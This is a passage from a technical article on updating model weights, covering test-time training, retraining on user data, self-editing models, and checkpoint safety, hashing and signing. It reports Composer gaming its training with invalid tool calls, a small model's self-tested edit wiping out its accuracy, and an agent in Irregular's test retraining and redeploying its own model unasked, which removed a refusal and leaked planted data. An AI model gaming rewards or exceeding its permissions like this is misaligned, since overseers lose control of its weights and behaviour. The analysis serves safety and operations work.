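Abbas and colleagues propose measuring drift between versions as the share of test requests that lead to a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or asking a person. If 14 of 200 requests do, the drift is 7 per cent. Two runs of an unchanged agent will also differ somewhat, so that difference needs to be subtracted or at least kept in mind. The measure misses cases where the agent still answers but the answer has become wrong, so someone has to check the content separately.

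Suppose an agent refused 48 of 50 harmful requests last month and now refuses 27. If restoring last month's notes raises that to 47, while restoring its old instructions or code barely changes it, the notes are the likely cause. But if restoring either the notes or the instructions alone brings refusals back, the drop probably depends on both the new notes and the new instructions. Perhaps the notes contain a bad habit and the new instructions require the model to follow its notes.

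It's also possible that clearing the stores one at a time changes nothing, because the agent may have written the same bad rule in two of them. The next step is to clear them in pairs. An agent with five stores has ten pairs to test.

This approach would also help with the uncertainty in the misevolution study, which reported refusal rates for only two of the four combinations of notes and instructions:

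| | No notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 99.4% | No result |
| Instructions to use past experience | No result | 54.4% |

If the agent refused nearly everything with the new instructions and no notes, the notes probably caused the fall in refusals. If it refused only about half, the instructions alone would be enough to explain the fall.

Once developers know which store holds the harmful entry, it's usually better to find and remove that entry than to leave the whole store empty. SE-Agent's memory also helped it fix more bugs, and it would probably lose that benefit if all of its memory were cleared.

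## Systems that change their weights while in use

Some systems update their weights after release, in a few cases while still working on a problem. The effect on developers' control depends on what triggers the update, which copy of the weights it changes, and whether anyone keeps the result. A change to a temporary copy disappears when the task ends, but a lasting change to the copy that serves customers produces a new model, which needs new tests.

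| Kind of system | What triggers an update | Which copy changes | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training with a reset | A new task or input | A temporary copy or adapter | No |
| Test-time training that accumulates | A new task or input | The working copy | Yes, it carries over to the next task |
| Frequent retraining on user interactions | A regular cycle | A training copy, which then replaces the one in service | Yes |
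| A model that edits its own weights | A request to improve | A separate copy | Only if the model submits the edit and someone deploys it |
| An agent that retrains its own model | The agent's choice of how to do a job | The model in service | Yes |

The same training technique can produce different kinds of update. A low-rank adapter can be a permanent part of a product or last for a single problem, and *MMLA* (2026) argues that the kind of update depends only on when the adapter is trained and whether it is reused. One example there is Policy of Thoughts, which trains an adapter while the model searches for a solution to one problem. The model uses the adapter for the rest of the search, and the software then deletes it.

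### Test-time training

Ordinary inference has no training target, so test-time training takes one from the task. In a long document, the target can be the next word, because the software already has the whole text. In a puzzle that comes with worked examples, it can be the answer to one of those examples. For some tasks, a program can score the model's attempts.

The procedure usually goes like this:

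1. A task arrives, and the software copies the weights it is going to change or attaches a new adapter.
2. It builds training examples from the task.
3. It runs some training steps on these examples, using gradients as in ordinary training.
4. The updated model attempts the task.
5. The software either discards the update or keeps it as the starting point for the next task.

The choice in the last step has large effects. In the one-weight model from earlier, ten steps towards a target of 3 took *w* from 2.0 to 2.89. Suppose a second task then gets ten steps of its own:

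| | *w* at the start of the second task | Result if the target is 3.2 | Result if the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reset | 2.0 | 3.07 | 1.11 |
| Accumulating | 2.89 | 3.17 | 1.20 |

Keeping the first update helps if the second task is similar and hurts if it is very different. If the system resets after every task, *w* returns to 2.0, so test results from the original model still apply to the model that starts each task. If updates accumulate, developers can restore *w* to 2.0 only if someone saved that value.

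AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, trains on one problem at a time. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. According to DeepMind's November 2025 paper in *Nature*, the system tackles the hardest problems by generating millions of variants of each and training on its attempts to prove them. The checker shows which attempts succeed, so nobody has to supply the answers. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one. It needed days of computation, while human contestants get nine hours. Most everyday tasks lack a checker as reliable as Lean, which limits where this approach can work.

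A system that resets its weights can't build on what it learned last time. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested a method called In-place TTT, which updates some weights for each input and resets them before the next. They asked the model to read companies' annual reports, year by year, and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Its accuracy averaged 46.9 per cent and was never clearly different from the unmodified model's. One would expect this, because the resets prevent the model from learning trends that show up only across many reports.

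Hope, an experimental design from Google's Nested Learning project, is intended as a middle ground. It replaces the small network inside each layer with a chain of networks that update at different rates. Each network keeps its weights fixed for a stretch of text, then makes a single update based on the whole stretch. If one network updates every 500 tokens and another every 5,000, a 50,000-token text will change the first 100 times and the second 10 times. The slower network is meant to retain information that the faster one overwrites.

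Google researchers added this chain to Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained the result on another 15 billion tokens. They then gave it material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written resources, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language when given the second. With three update rates, it did nearly as well as a model that learned only one language. The result is encouraging, but the test was narrow, and the result is compatible with Bing Liu's view that the method only makes a model forget somewhat less.

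Updating the weights separately for each user also makes a model harder to serve. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for 1,000 users would take up 16 terabytes. An adapter with 20 million weights would take up only 40 megabytes per user, or 40 gigabytes in all. But a server gets much of its speed from processing many users' requests together with the same weights, and it loses some of that speed when each user has different ones.

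### Retraining on user interactions

Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, retrains some of its models on what its users do. Training for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewards suggestions that users accept and penalizes those they reject. In September 2025, Cursor said it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026, it reported a cycle of about five hours for Composer, its coding agent.

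Each version of these models still has fixed weights while it serves users, because training happens on a separate copy, but the product appears to users to keep learning. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could release 33 in a week, and it would have replaced a model nine times by the time a two-day safety test of that model finished.

Frequent retraining can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Cursor found that Composer had learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those attempts and the model wasn't penalized for them. The company fixed this by counting them as failures. Such errors can reach users within hours, so the automatic tests between training and release have to catch them.

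### A model that edits its own weights

A model can also help change its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training examples and choose some of the training settings. Ordinary fine-tuning then made lasting changes to its weights.

In early November 2026, researchers at MIT let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a much smaller model directly, without fine-tuning. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the smaller model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had covered earlier experiments in which people made such edits.

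Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported that a model had edited a copy of itself. They asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics. The model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, although nearly all the answers it finished were right. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its token limit.

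A session in the main experiment went as follows:

1. The model answered 256 practice problems. The software graded the answers and told the model how many had run out of tokens.
2. The model wrote Python code to inspect the weights of the copy and change some of them.
3. It could request up to 20 test runs. In some, the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, so that the answers could be compared in pairs. In others, the software returned the numbers that the layers produced as the copy read a text.
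4. The model used the results to keep, change or drop its edit.
5. Once the model had settled on an edit, the software tested it on another 256 problems that the session could not read.
6. The model saw the result, then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

The Python session blocked ordinary training. It switched gradients off and rejected any code that computed them or ran an optimizer, the part of training software that adjusts the weights. It also rejected code that loaded a model or used the internet. The model therefore had to work out every weight change itself and write it as code.

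The model doing the editing never changed during a session, though the study's title is easy to misread on this point. The software reloaded the model's original weights before each reply and used the edited copy only for test runs. So a bad edit couldn't damage the model's reasoning partway through a session, and a submitted edit was in effect a proposal for a new checkpoint.

Many of the edits used the formula

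*W* − *α u u*ᵀ *W*

where *W* is a matrix of weights, *u* is a direction of length one, and *α* sets the strength. The formula multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *u* by 1 − *α* and leaves the rest alone. To find a direction, the model compared the layers' output for answers that finished and answers that did not. With *α* = 0.05, the part along *u* shrinks by 5 per cent. With *α* = 5, it becomes −4 times its original size, which reverses it and makes it much larger.

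Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions in this form. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The researchers tested each submitted edit on 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with eight answers per problem.

| Version | Edit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 57.2% |
| Session 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% |
| Session 2 | Reversed and enlarged one direction in the last layer | 61.3% |
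| Session 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% |

The gain of 6.6 percentage points in session 8 is very unlikely to be chance, but the small gain in session 1 could be. The setting belongs to layers that keep a running summary of the text. According to the model's explanation, raising it makes old information fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a slightly larger change than the gain in accuracy. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics. Finishing more answers is still useful, and the edit adds no computation to each answer.

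In Fan and colleagues' experiment, all eight sessions started from the base weights and differed only in their random seed, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the sessions. This happened because the three submitted edits came in order of increasing accuracy, which would occur one time in six if their order were random. The experiment shows that a model can find a helpful edit, but it gives no evidence that such gains add up over time.

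Smaller models from the same family did badly with the same task and tools:

- **2 billion weights.** The model made no edit. About 90 per cent of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model that had no weights to change.
- **4 billion weights.** The edited copy solved nothing in any of the model's 17 paired tests, while the unedited version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems. The model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
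- **9 billion weights.** The model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show any loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The evidence is weak, because each small model had only one session on its own weights, without the final test on reserved problems. The largest model also withdrew its edit in its first session, which had the same token limit as the small models' sessions. But the failure of the 9-billion-weight model is a good reason never to let a model approve its own update, since a simple outside test would have caught it.

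The large model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the normal weights. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The researchers told the model only that some values were corrupt. It searched the matrices for unusually large values and found one weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the typical size. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others.

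The repair raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from zero to 33.0 per cent; the original model scored 58.5 per cent. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0 per cent, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy. On six sets of image problems, the repair raised accuracy from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original, although the model had tested its repair only on text.

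The undamaged model did the reasoning, so this was not quite a case of a damaged model repairing itself. The damage was also unusually easy to find. Noise at 20 and 60 times the normal spread had barely affected accuracy, so the researchers used an extreme version that stood out in a simple search for large numbers. A developer with a clean checkpoint could have restored all of the lost accuracy by copying a file.

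People can read these edits. The best one adds 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers, which is far easier to describe and undo than the millions of small changes that fine-tuning makes. But reading it doesn't show how the model will behave. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model after it has been tested for both safety and skill, though their own tests covered only mathematics and images. As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the study, which had not been peer reviewed.

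### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

Fan and colleagues explicitly asked for a change to the weights. In September 2026, the security lab Irregular reported that an agent had changed weights without being asked. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes the test. The agent ran on an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba and maintained an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. The testers told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers about kelp, asked it to make sure the application could handle their queries, and gave it full access to the command line.

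The agent fine-tuned the model behind the application instead of changing the application's code, then deployed the new version. The agent ran on the same model, so it also replaced its own weights.

The retraining had side effects. Irregular had planted six made-up private details in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a home address, without access to that data. In another test, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the testers had trained into the model.

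This is weak evidence of intention, because fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and the agent had been told to solve the problem with whatever the command line offered. The test was also a demonstration in a setting that Irregular designed, so it can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. But it does show that whether weights stay fixed depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can run training software, write to the folder that holds the weights and restart the model server can replace its own model, even if the product is documented as having fixed weights. Removing any one of these permissions would block this route, and checking the hash of the weights at every restart would reveal a swap.

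### Why lasting updates remain hard

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured catastrophic forgetting using about the simplest lesson possible, a single fact. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and trained Qwen3 models on 20 of them, one at a time. Each round of training updated the weights left by the previous one.

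The study compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same statement of a fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples: rewordings of the fact, questions about it, consequences drawn from it and contrasts with common knowledge.

To distinguish reciting a fact from using it, the researchers scored each answer in two ways. One question asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. Lenient scoring accepted an answer that only stated the melting rule, while strict scoring required the conclusion that the container would melt. If a model scores 80 per cent under lenient scoring and 53 per cent under strict scoring, it could state the fact but not use it on 27 per cent of the questions.

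The gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements but only 3 to 4 with varied examples. The varied examples included consequences, so the model might have seen conclusions like those in the test. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model only on varied rewordings and simple recall questions. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so variety itself seems to help.

Keeping the facts was harder than learning them. After all 20 short lessons, a model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts under strict scoring. Training on varied examples raised this to 46 per cent. That is much better, but a product that forgot more than half of what it had learned would still not be much use.

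The next experiment had a less obvious result. The researchers taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training material for each part separately. They then measured how well the model could still use the first fact:

| | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

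Whether the model could still recall the first fact depended on how the researchers taught it the later ones. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it carefully, because a careless later update may stop the model from recalling it. The same could be true of a safety rule, although the study tested only facts.

Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave the statement of that fact a higher probability than the original model did. In the median case, 69 per cent of the increase in log-probability from the original lesson remained. The July 2026 version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that, in models trained by repetition, 70 per cent of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained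 the most recently taught fact. This suggests that later training often makes a model answer with the newest fact but leaves much of the stored information about earlier ones in place. A company therefore can't show that a model has lost a piece of private information just by asking it a few questions.

Full fine-tuning is often expensive and prone to interference, according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), so many methods confine each update to a small set of weights, such as an adapter. O'Neill and colleagues tried a version that pushes each new adapter to work in different directions from the earlier ones. The overlap between adapters fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7 per cent with the method and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

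These were small models, and most of the invented facts contradicted things the models had already learned, which may have made the invented facts harder to retain. The lessons also didn't repeat the earlier facts, though doing so would probably have helped.

### When a change to the weights is worth it

A developer can put a single fact in the model's context instead of changing its weights. The original Qwen3 model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly under lenient scoring when the relevant fact was in its prompt. According to the July version of the study, context is the more reliable place for facts that a model has to combine or keep.

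Harrington and colleagues tested a wider range of lessons and reached a different conclusion. They compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, some of which changed only the prompt or a file of advice, while others changed the weights. No method was always best, but prompts alone were not enough in most of their tests.

In one test, the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering biology questions. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the best version, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain was lost when GEPA moved on to biology. The most stable method was a form of self-distillation called SDFT, in which the updated model learns the new task while imitating its previous version. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their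 starting levels.

The same stability became a weakness when the facts changed. Harrington and colleagues collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and others that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, has the model make several attempts at a task and strengthens the better ones. It was better at learning the changed facts without damaging the others, but it did badly on the share-price task, where the feedback was mostly noise.

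GEPA got worse at the finance task because it kept rewriting a single prompt. A developer could avoid this by saving the finance prompt and loading it for finance questions, which would take almost no extra storage or compute. This weakens the case against prompts, although the system would have to identify the type of task, as it would with a separate adapter for each task. Harrington and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models may make better use of a prompt than Qwen3-8B does, and they warn against treating their results as a ranking.

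Their test with agents is closer to real work. It used chains of jobs in a web application, each depending on the one before, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook of past experience raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40 per cent. The results aren't directly comparable, because the models and the lessons differed. But before fine-tuning, the small model had failed every chain longer than one step, which suggests that training is most valuable when a model lacks a basic skill that notes could build on.

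This fits what O'Neill and colleagues found. A fact can be written in a sentence and included in a prompt, but the skill of operating a web application is much harder to write down, so storing it in the weights has an advantage. Patel's dispute with Amodei depended on the same distinction.

A system can also improve its context and weights together, as Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues do in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. The context absorbs the details of a task quickly, while the weights change slowly and stay closer to the original model. On reasoning tasks, their method needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required, and it reached a higher final score. The trained model's output probabilities also stayed closer to the original's, with up to 70 per cent lower KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities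 differ. When the tasks kept changing, the combined method continued to learn new ones after weight training alone had stalled.

The benefit of adapting both in context and in weights may depend on how the weights are trained. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that adapt in context, in weights or in both. When GRPO weight training was added to an agent that already adapted in context, the agent still made fewer lookups, and it inspected and verified its work more. SDPO, another way of training the weights, did not consistently produce both effects.

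## Saving a checkpoint that can be restored

Developers need a copy of the old weights before they make a lasting update. That copy may be useless if, for example, the tokenizer is missing or a faulty chip corrupted the weights before the save. What developers need to save also depends on how they plan to use the checkpoint.

### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | What to save |
|---|---|
| Serve users | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, and the instructions and settings used in the product |
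| Resume training | Weights, configuration and tokenizer, plus optimizer state, learning-rate schedule, step count, random-number state and position in the data |
| Keep evidence | The exact files in service, including any adapters, plus prompts, software versions and test results |

The configuration describes the model's design, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. If the right tokenizer turns "boat" into 500 and the wrong one turns it into 731, the model will treat "boat" as whatever token it learned as 731. Its answers will probably be nonsense, even though every weight is correct. If the prompt containing the company's instructions is missing, the problem is harder to notice because the restored model still answers fluently.

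A checkpoint also needs to record the training run's position in the data. Without it, a resumed run may repeat some text and skip the rest. Saving the random-number state lets the run continue with the same sequence of random choices.

The optimizer state is the largest extra item. Developers train most large models with an optimizer called Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and another of their squares, *v*. It then moves the weight by

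step size × *m* / √*v*

Suppose the gradients for one weight have been alternating between +1 and −1. They mostly cancel out, so with the usual settings *m* is about 0.05 in size while *v* is 1, and each update moves the weight by about 5 per cent of the step size. If a restart wipes both averages, Adam bases its next update on the first new gradient alone, and the weight moves by the full step size, about 19 times as far as before. This can happen to billions of weights at once. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving out the optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

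Someone starting a new round of fine-tuning usually doesn't need the old optimizer state, because new training normally begins with a fresh optimizer and small steps.

A checkpoint kept as evidence has to match the model that users received. Many companies serve a quantized model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. If a company archives only the original, an investigator can't be sure of reproducing what the quantized version did. For an agent, the evidence also includes its notes and code.

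### How large a checkpoint is

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A checkpoint for resuming training is about seven times as large in a common setup, which *ZeRO* (2019) broke down as follows:

| Part | Bytes per weight | Size for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
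| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Training uses the 16-bit weights for computation because this is faster, but it applies each update to the 32-bit copy because rounding to 16 bits would erase tiny changes. Gradients also take up memory during training, but they don't need to be saved in a checkpoint because the next step computes new ones.

Fourteen bytes per weight is common but not universal. *M+Adam* (2026) lists setups that need six or eight bytes per weight, or 420 or 560 gigabytes for this model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, gives a measured checkpoint size of 1,295 gigabytes for training a model with 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

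### How often to save

Large training runs use thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) that work in step, and one failure can stop them all. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. If each save takes time *C*, failures come once every *M* on average, and the job saves at intervals of *T*, the share of time lost is roughly

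*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes halfway through an interval on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides a well-known example. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. If each save had taken one minute, the best interval would have been about 19 minutes:

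- *M* = 54 × 24 / 419 = 3.09 hours, or 186 minutes
- *T* = √(2 × 1 × 186) = 19.3 minutes
- time lost = 1/19.3 + 19.3/372 = 5.2% + 5.2% = 10.4%

The interval between saves doesn't have to be exact. Saving every 10 minutes would have lost 12.7 per cent of the time, and saving every 40 minutes would have lost 13.3 per cent. Meta reported that over 90 per cent of the elapsed time went on useful training. The remaining time also included restarts, so each save probably held up training for less than a minute.

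Lablup's run was smaller, with 60 machines of eight GPUs each, and failures came only every 56.2 hours. Saves took an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. In the main phase of training, the team saved every 133.5 minutes. At that interval, saving and redoing lost work took about 2.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent at the best interval. Each abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of work on average, and loading the checkpoint and data at the start of a session took another 33 minutes.

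Restarts become the main problem in the largest clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's experience in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. With about 32,000 GPUs, checkpoints and restarts worked well enough, and the job lost 3 to 5 per cent of its time. With 100,000 GPUs, the researchers expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for useful work.

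Young's formula ignores the time a restart takes. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a version that adds it as *R*:

*T* = *C* + √(*C*² + 2*C*(*M* + *R*))

With a one-minute save and Meta's figures, this gives an interval of 8.5 minutes, while Young's formula gives six. The choice hardly matters, because according to the same model the cluster would do useful work about 49 per cent of the time with the longer interval and 48 per cent with the shorter one. Meta gained far more by changing how the job restarts. When a GPU fails, only the group of machines that contains it restarts, while other groups with full copies of the model keep training. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80 per cent.

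Estimates of the failure rate vary. Lee and colleagues extrapolate from earlier data to one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and one every five minutes at 600,000. Any team can measure its own *M* by dividing its running time by the number of failures, which is better than using a figure from another cluster.

### Writing the file

A training job doesn't have to stop for the whole save. It can copy the weights and optimizer state into ordinary memory, then write them to disk in the background while training continues. The weights and optimizer state don't change during the forward and backward passes, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out, so the software can safely copy them then. The copying has to finish before the next update, or the file could mix weights from two different steps.

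In a large run, each machine writes its own part of the checkpoint. In Lablup's run, 48 machines wrote about 26 gigabytes each and the other 12 wrote about 2 gigabytes each. The checkpoint is incomplete if a single part is missing. A safe procedure is therefore:

1. Write the new checkpoint to a new location, never over the last good one.
2. Wait until every machine confirms that it has finished writing.
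3. Compute a hash of each file and save the list of names and hashes, called a manifest.
4. Read the files back, compare them with the manifest and mark the checkpoint as complete.
5. Delete an older checkpoint only after this.

If the power fails during the first step, the previous checkpoint is still intact. Without the completion mark, an automatic restart might pick the newest folder and load an incomplete model.

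Where a checkpoint is stored also matters, because a copy in a machine's own memory loads quickly but disappears if that machine fails. *TierCheck* (2026) therefore spreads checkpoints across local memory, the memory of other machines and remote storage. *LayerCheck* (2026) reduces the amount of data written by saving layers at different times, so a restored model may combine layers from different steps. This may be acceptable for resuming training after a crash, which is its intended use. It would be a poor choice for evidence, because the original run may never have had that combination of weights.

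### When the saved weights are already wrong

A checkpoint file can be complete and still contain wrong numbers. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Training can then carry that error into the weights, and the next checkpoint will include it. The file's hash will still match, because the software computed it from the corrupted file.

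Salpekar and colleagues traced one numerical problem to 32 neighboring weights, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Problems of this general kind caused 37 interruptions in their 32,000-GPU job. They came from only seven machines, but finding each cause took several hours to several days.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes checking for this during training. Large jobs usually have several groups of GPUs that hold the same weights. SCOUT gives matching GPUs the same input and compares short signatures of their results. A GPU whose signature differs from the majority is probably faulty. SCOUT treats a checkpoint as trusted only after clean checks have covered it, and otherwise uses the latest verified one. The method requires most of the matching GPUs to work correctly, so it can't catch a software bug that makes every GPU produce the same wrong answer.

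These errors are also a reason to keep some older checkpoints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving every five to ten minutes on a 512-GPU job and keeping the last three checkpoints. That is sensible for ordinary crashes, but those three go back at most half an hour. If engineers take a day to discover corrupted weights, all three checkpoints may be corrupted. Also keeping one checkpoint a day would help, but it would take more storage. Lablup's storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of accumulated checkpoints.

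The most convincing way to check a checkpoint is to restore the model from it. For a serving checkpoint, the developer can load the files on a separate machine, using nothing from the original one, and compare the restored model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the original model's. For a training checkpoint, they can run a few more training steps and see whether the loss continues smoothly. These tests would probably reveal problems such as a missing tokenizer or lost optimizer state before the checkpoint is needed in an emergency.

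### File formats, hashes and signatures

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but the standard format used to rely on pickle, a Python tool for saving almost any kind of object. Opening a pickle file can run code, so someone who downloaded a model could end up running a stranger's program. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the company built the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file consists of a short header, which lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves.

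An outside security audit found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, by the research group EleutherAI. The audit also found that missing checks allowed files that were valid in a second format as well, and the developers fixed this. EleutherAI commissioned the audit with Hugging Face and Stability AI, but they published the full report. The format protects only the file that uses it. A model may come with separate code, and a checkpoint for resuming training may still use pickle for its other contents.

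A safe format doesn't show whether someone has altered the weights. Nobody can spot tampering by reading billions of numbers, which is why Google (2025) recommends cryptographic signatures for models. A hash detects a change only if the person checking has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. If the hash is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both.

A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for models. The software hashes every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. To verify the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes, compares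 them with the manifest and checks the signature. Changing one setting in the configuration makes the check fail, even if the weights are unchanged.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM address as the signer. If they accepted any valid signature, an intruder could replace the model and sign it with a different key.

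| Check | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Loading the weights shouldn't run hidden code | That the weights are correct |
| Matching hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | That the file was sound at that time |
| Valid signature | Someone with the expected key approved these files | That the model is safe, or that this is the latest version |
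| Successful test restore | The files are complete and work together | How the model behaves outside the test |

An old version's signature stays valid, so an intruder could replace the current model with an earlier one that has a known weakness. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate record of which version should be in service. The developer also needs to protect the private key, since anyone who can use it can sign a harmful model as the developer.

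### Who can read or replace a checkpoint

A second copy of the model protects against a broken disk, but it gives little protection against an intruder if the same account controls both copies. An intruder who takes over that account can overwrite both. So could a faulty script or an agent with too much access, like the one in Irregular's test.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving each part of the system only the access it needs:

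- The training job can add new checkpoints but can't change or delete completed ones.
- The servers that answer users can read the version they run, but can't write to it.
- The backup is under a separate account with different administrators, preferably in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period.
- The signing key is on another system, which signs a checkpoint only after someone has approved it.

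If the training job can't delete old checkpoints, another process has to, or the storage will fill up. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a compromised training job from destroying earlier checkpoints.

Developers also need to limit read access, because an intruder who can read the weights can copy them. Checking hashes and signatures won't reveal the theft, since copying leaves the originals unchanged, and the developer can't take the copy back. Every extra backup is another place to steal the model from. The 140-gigabyte weights file is the most attractive target because it is enough to run the model, so it should be protected at least as well as the much larger training checkpoint.

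### Which checkpoint to train further

Developers often choose a checkpoint by its validation loss, the model's average error on text held back from training. They tend to assume that the checkpoint with the lowest loss will also be the best after further training. In a 2026 article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues report that this assumption can fail.

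*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, a weight of 2.0 shrinks by 0.0002. The models, which had up to four billion weights, were then fine-tuned on the same tasks. In one group of models with a billion weights, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but the model trained at 0.3 did best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In another group, with four billion weights, a single setting was best on both measures. The models were trained separately, so the study doesn't directly compare checkpoints from one run.

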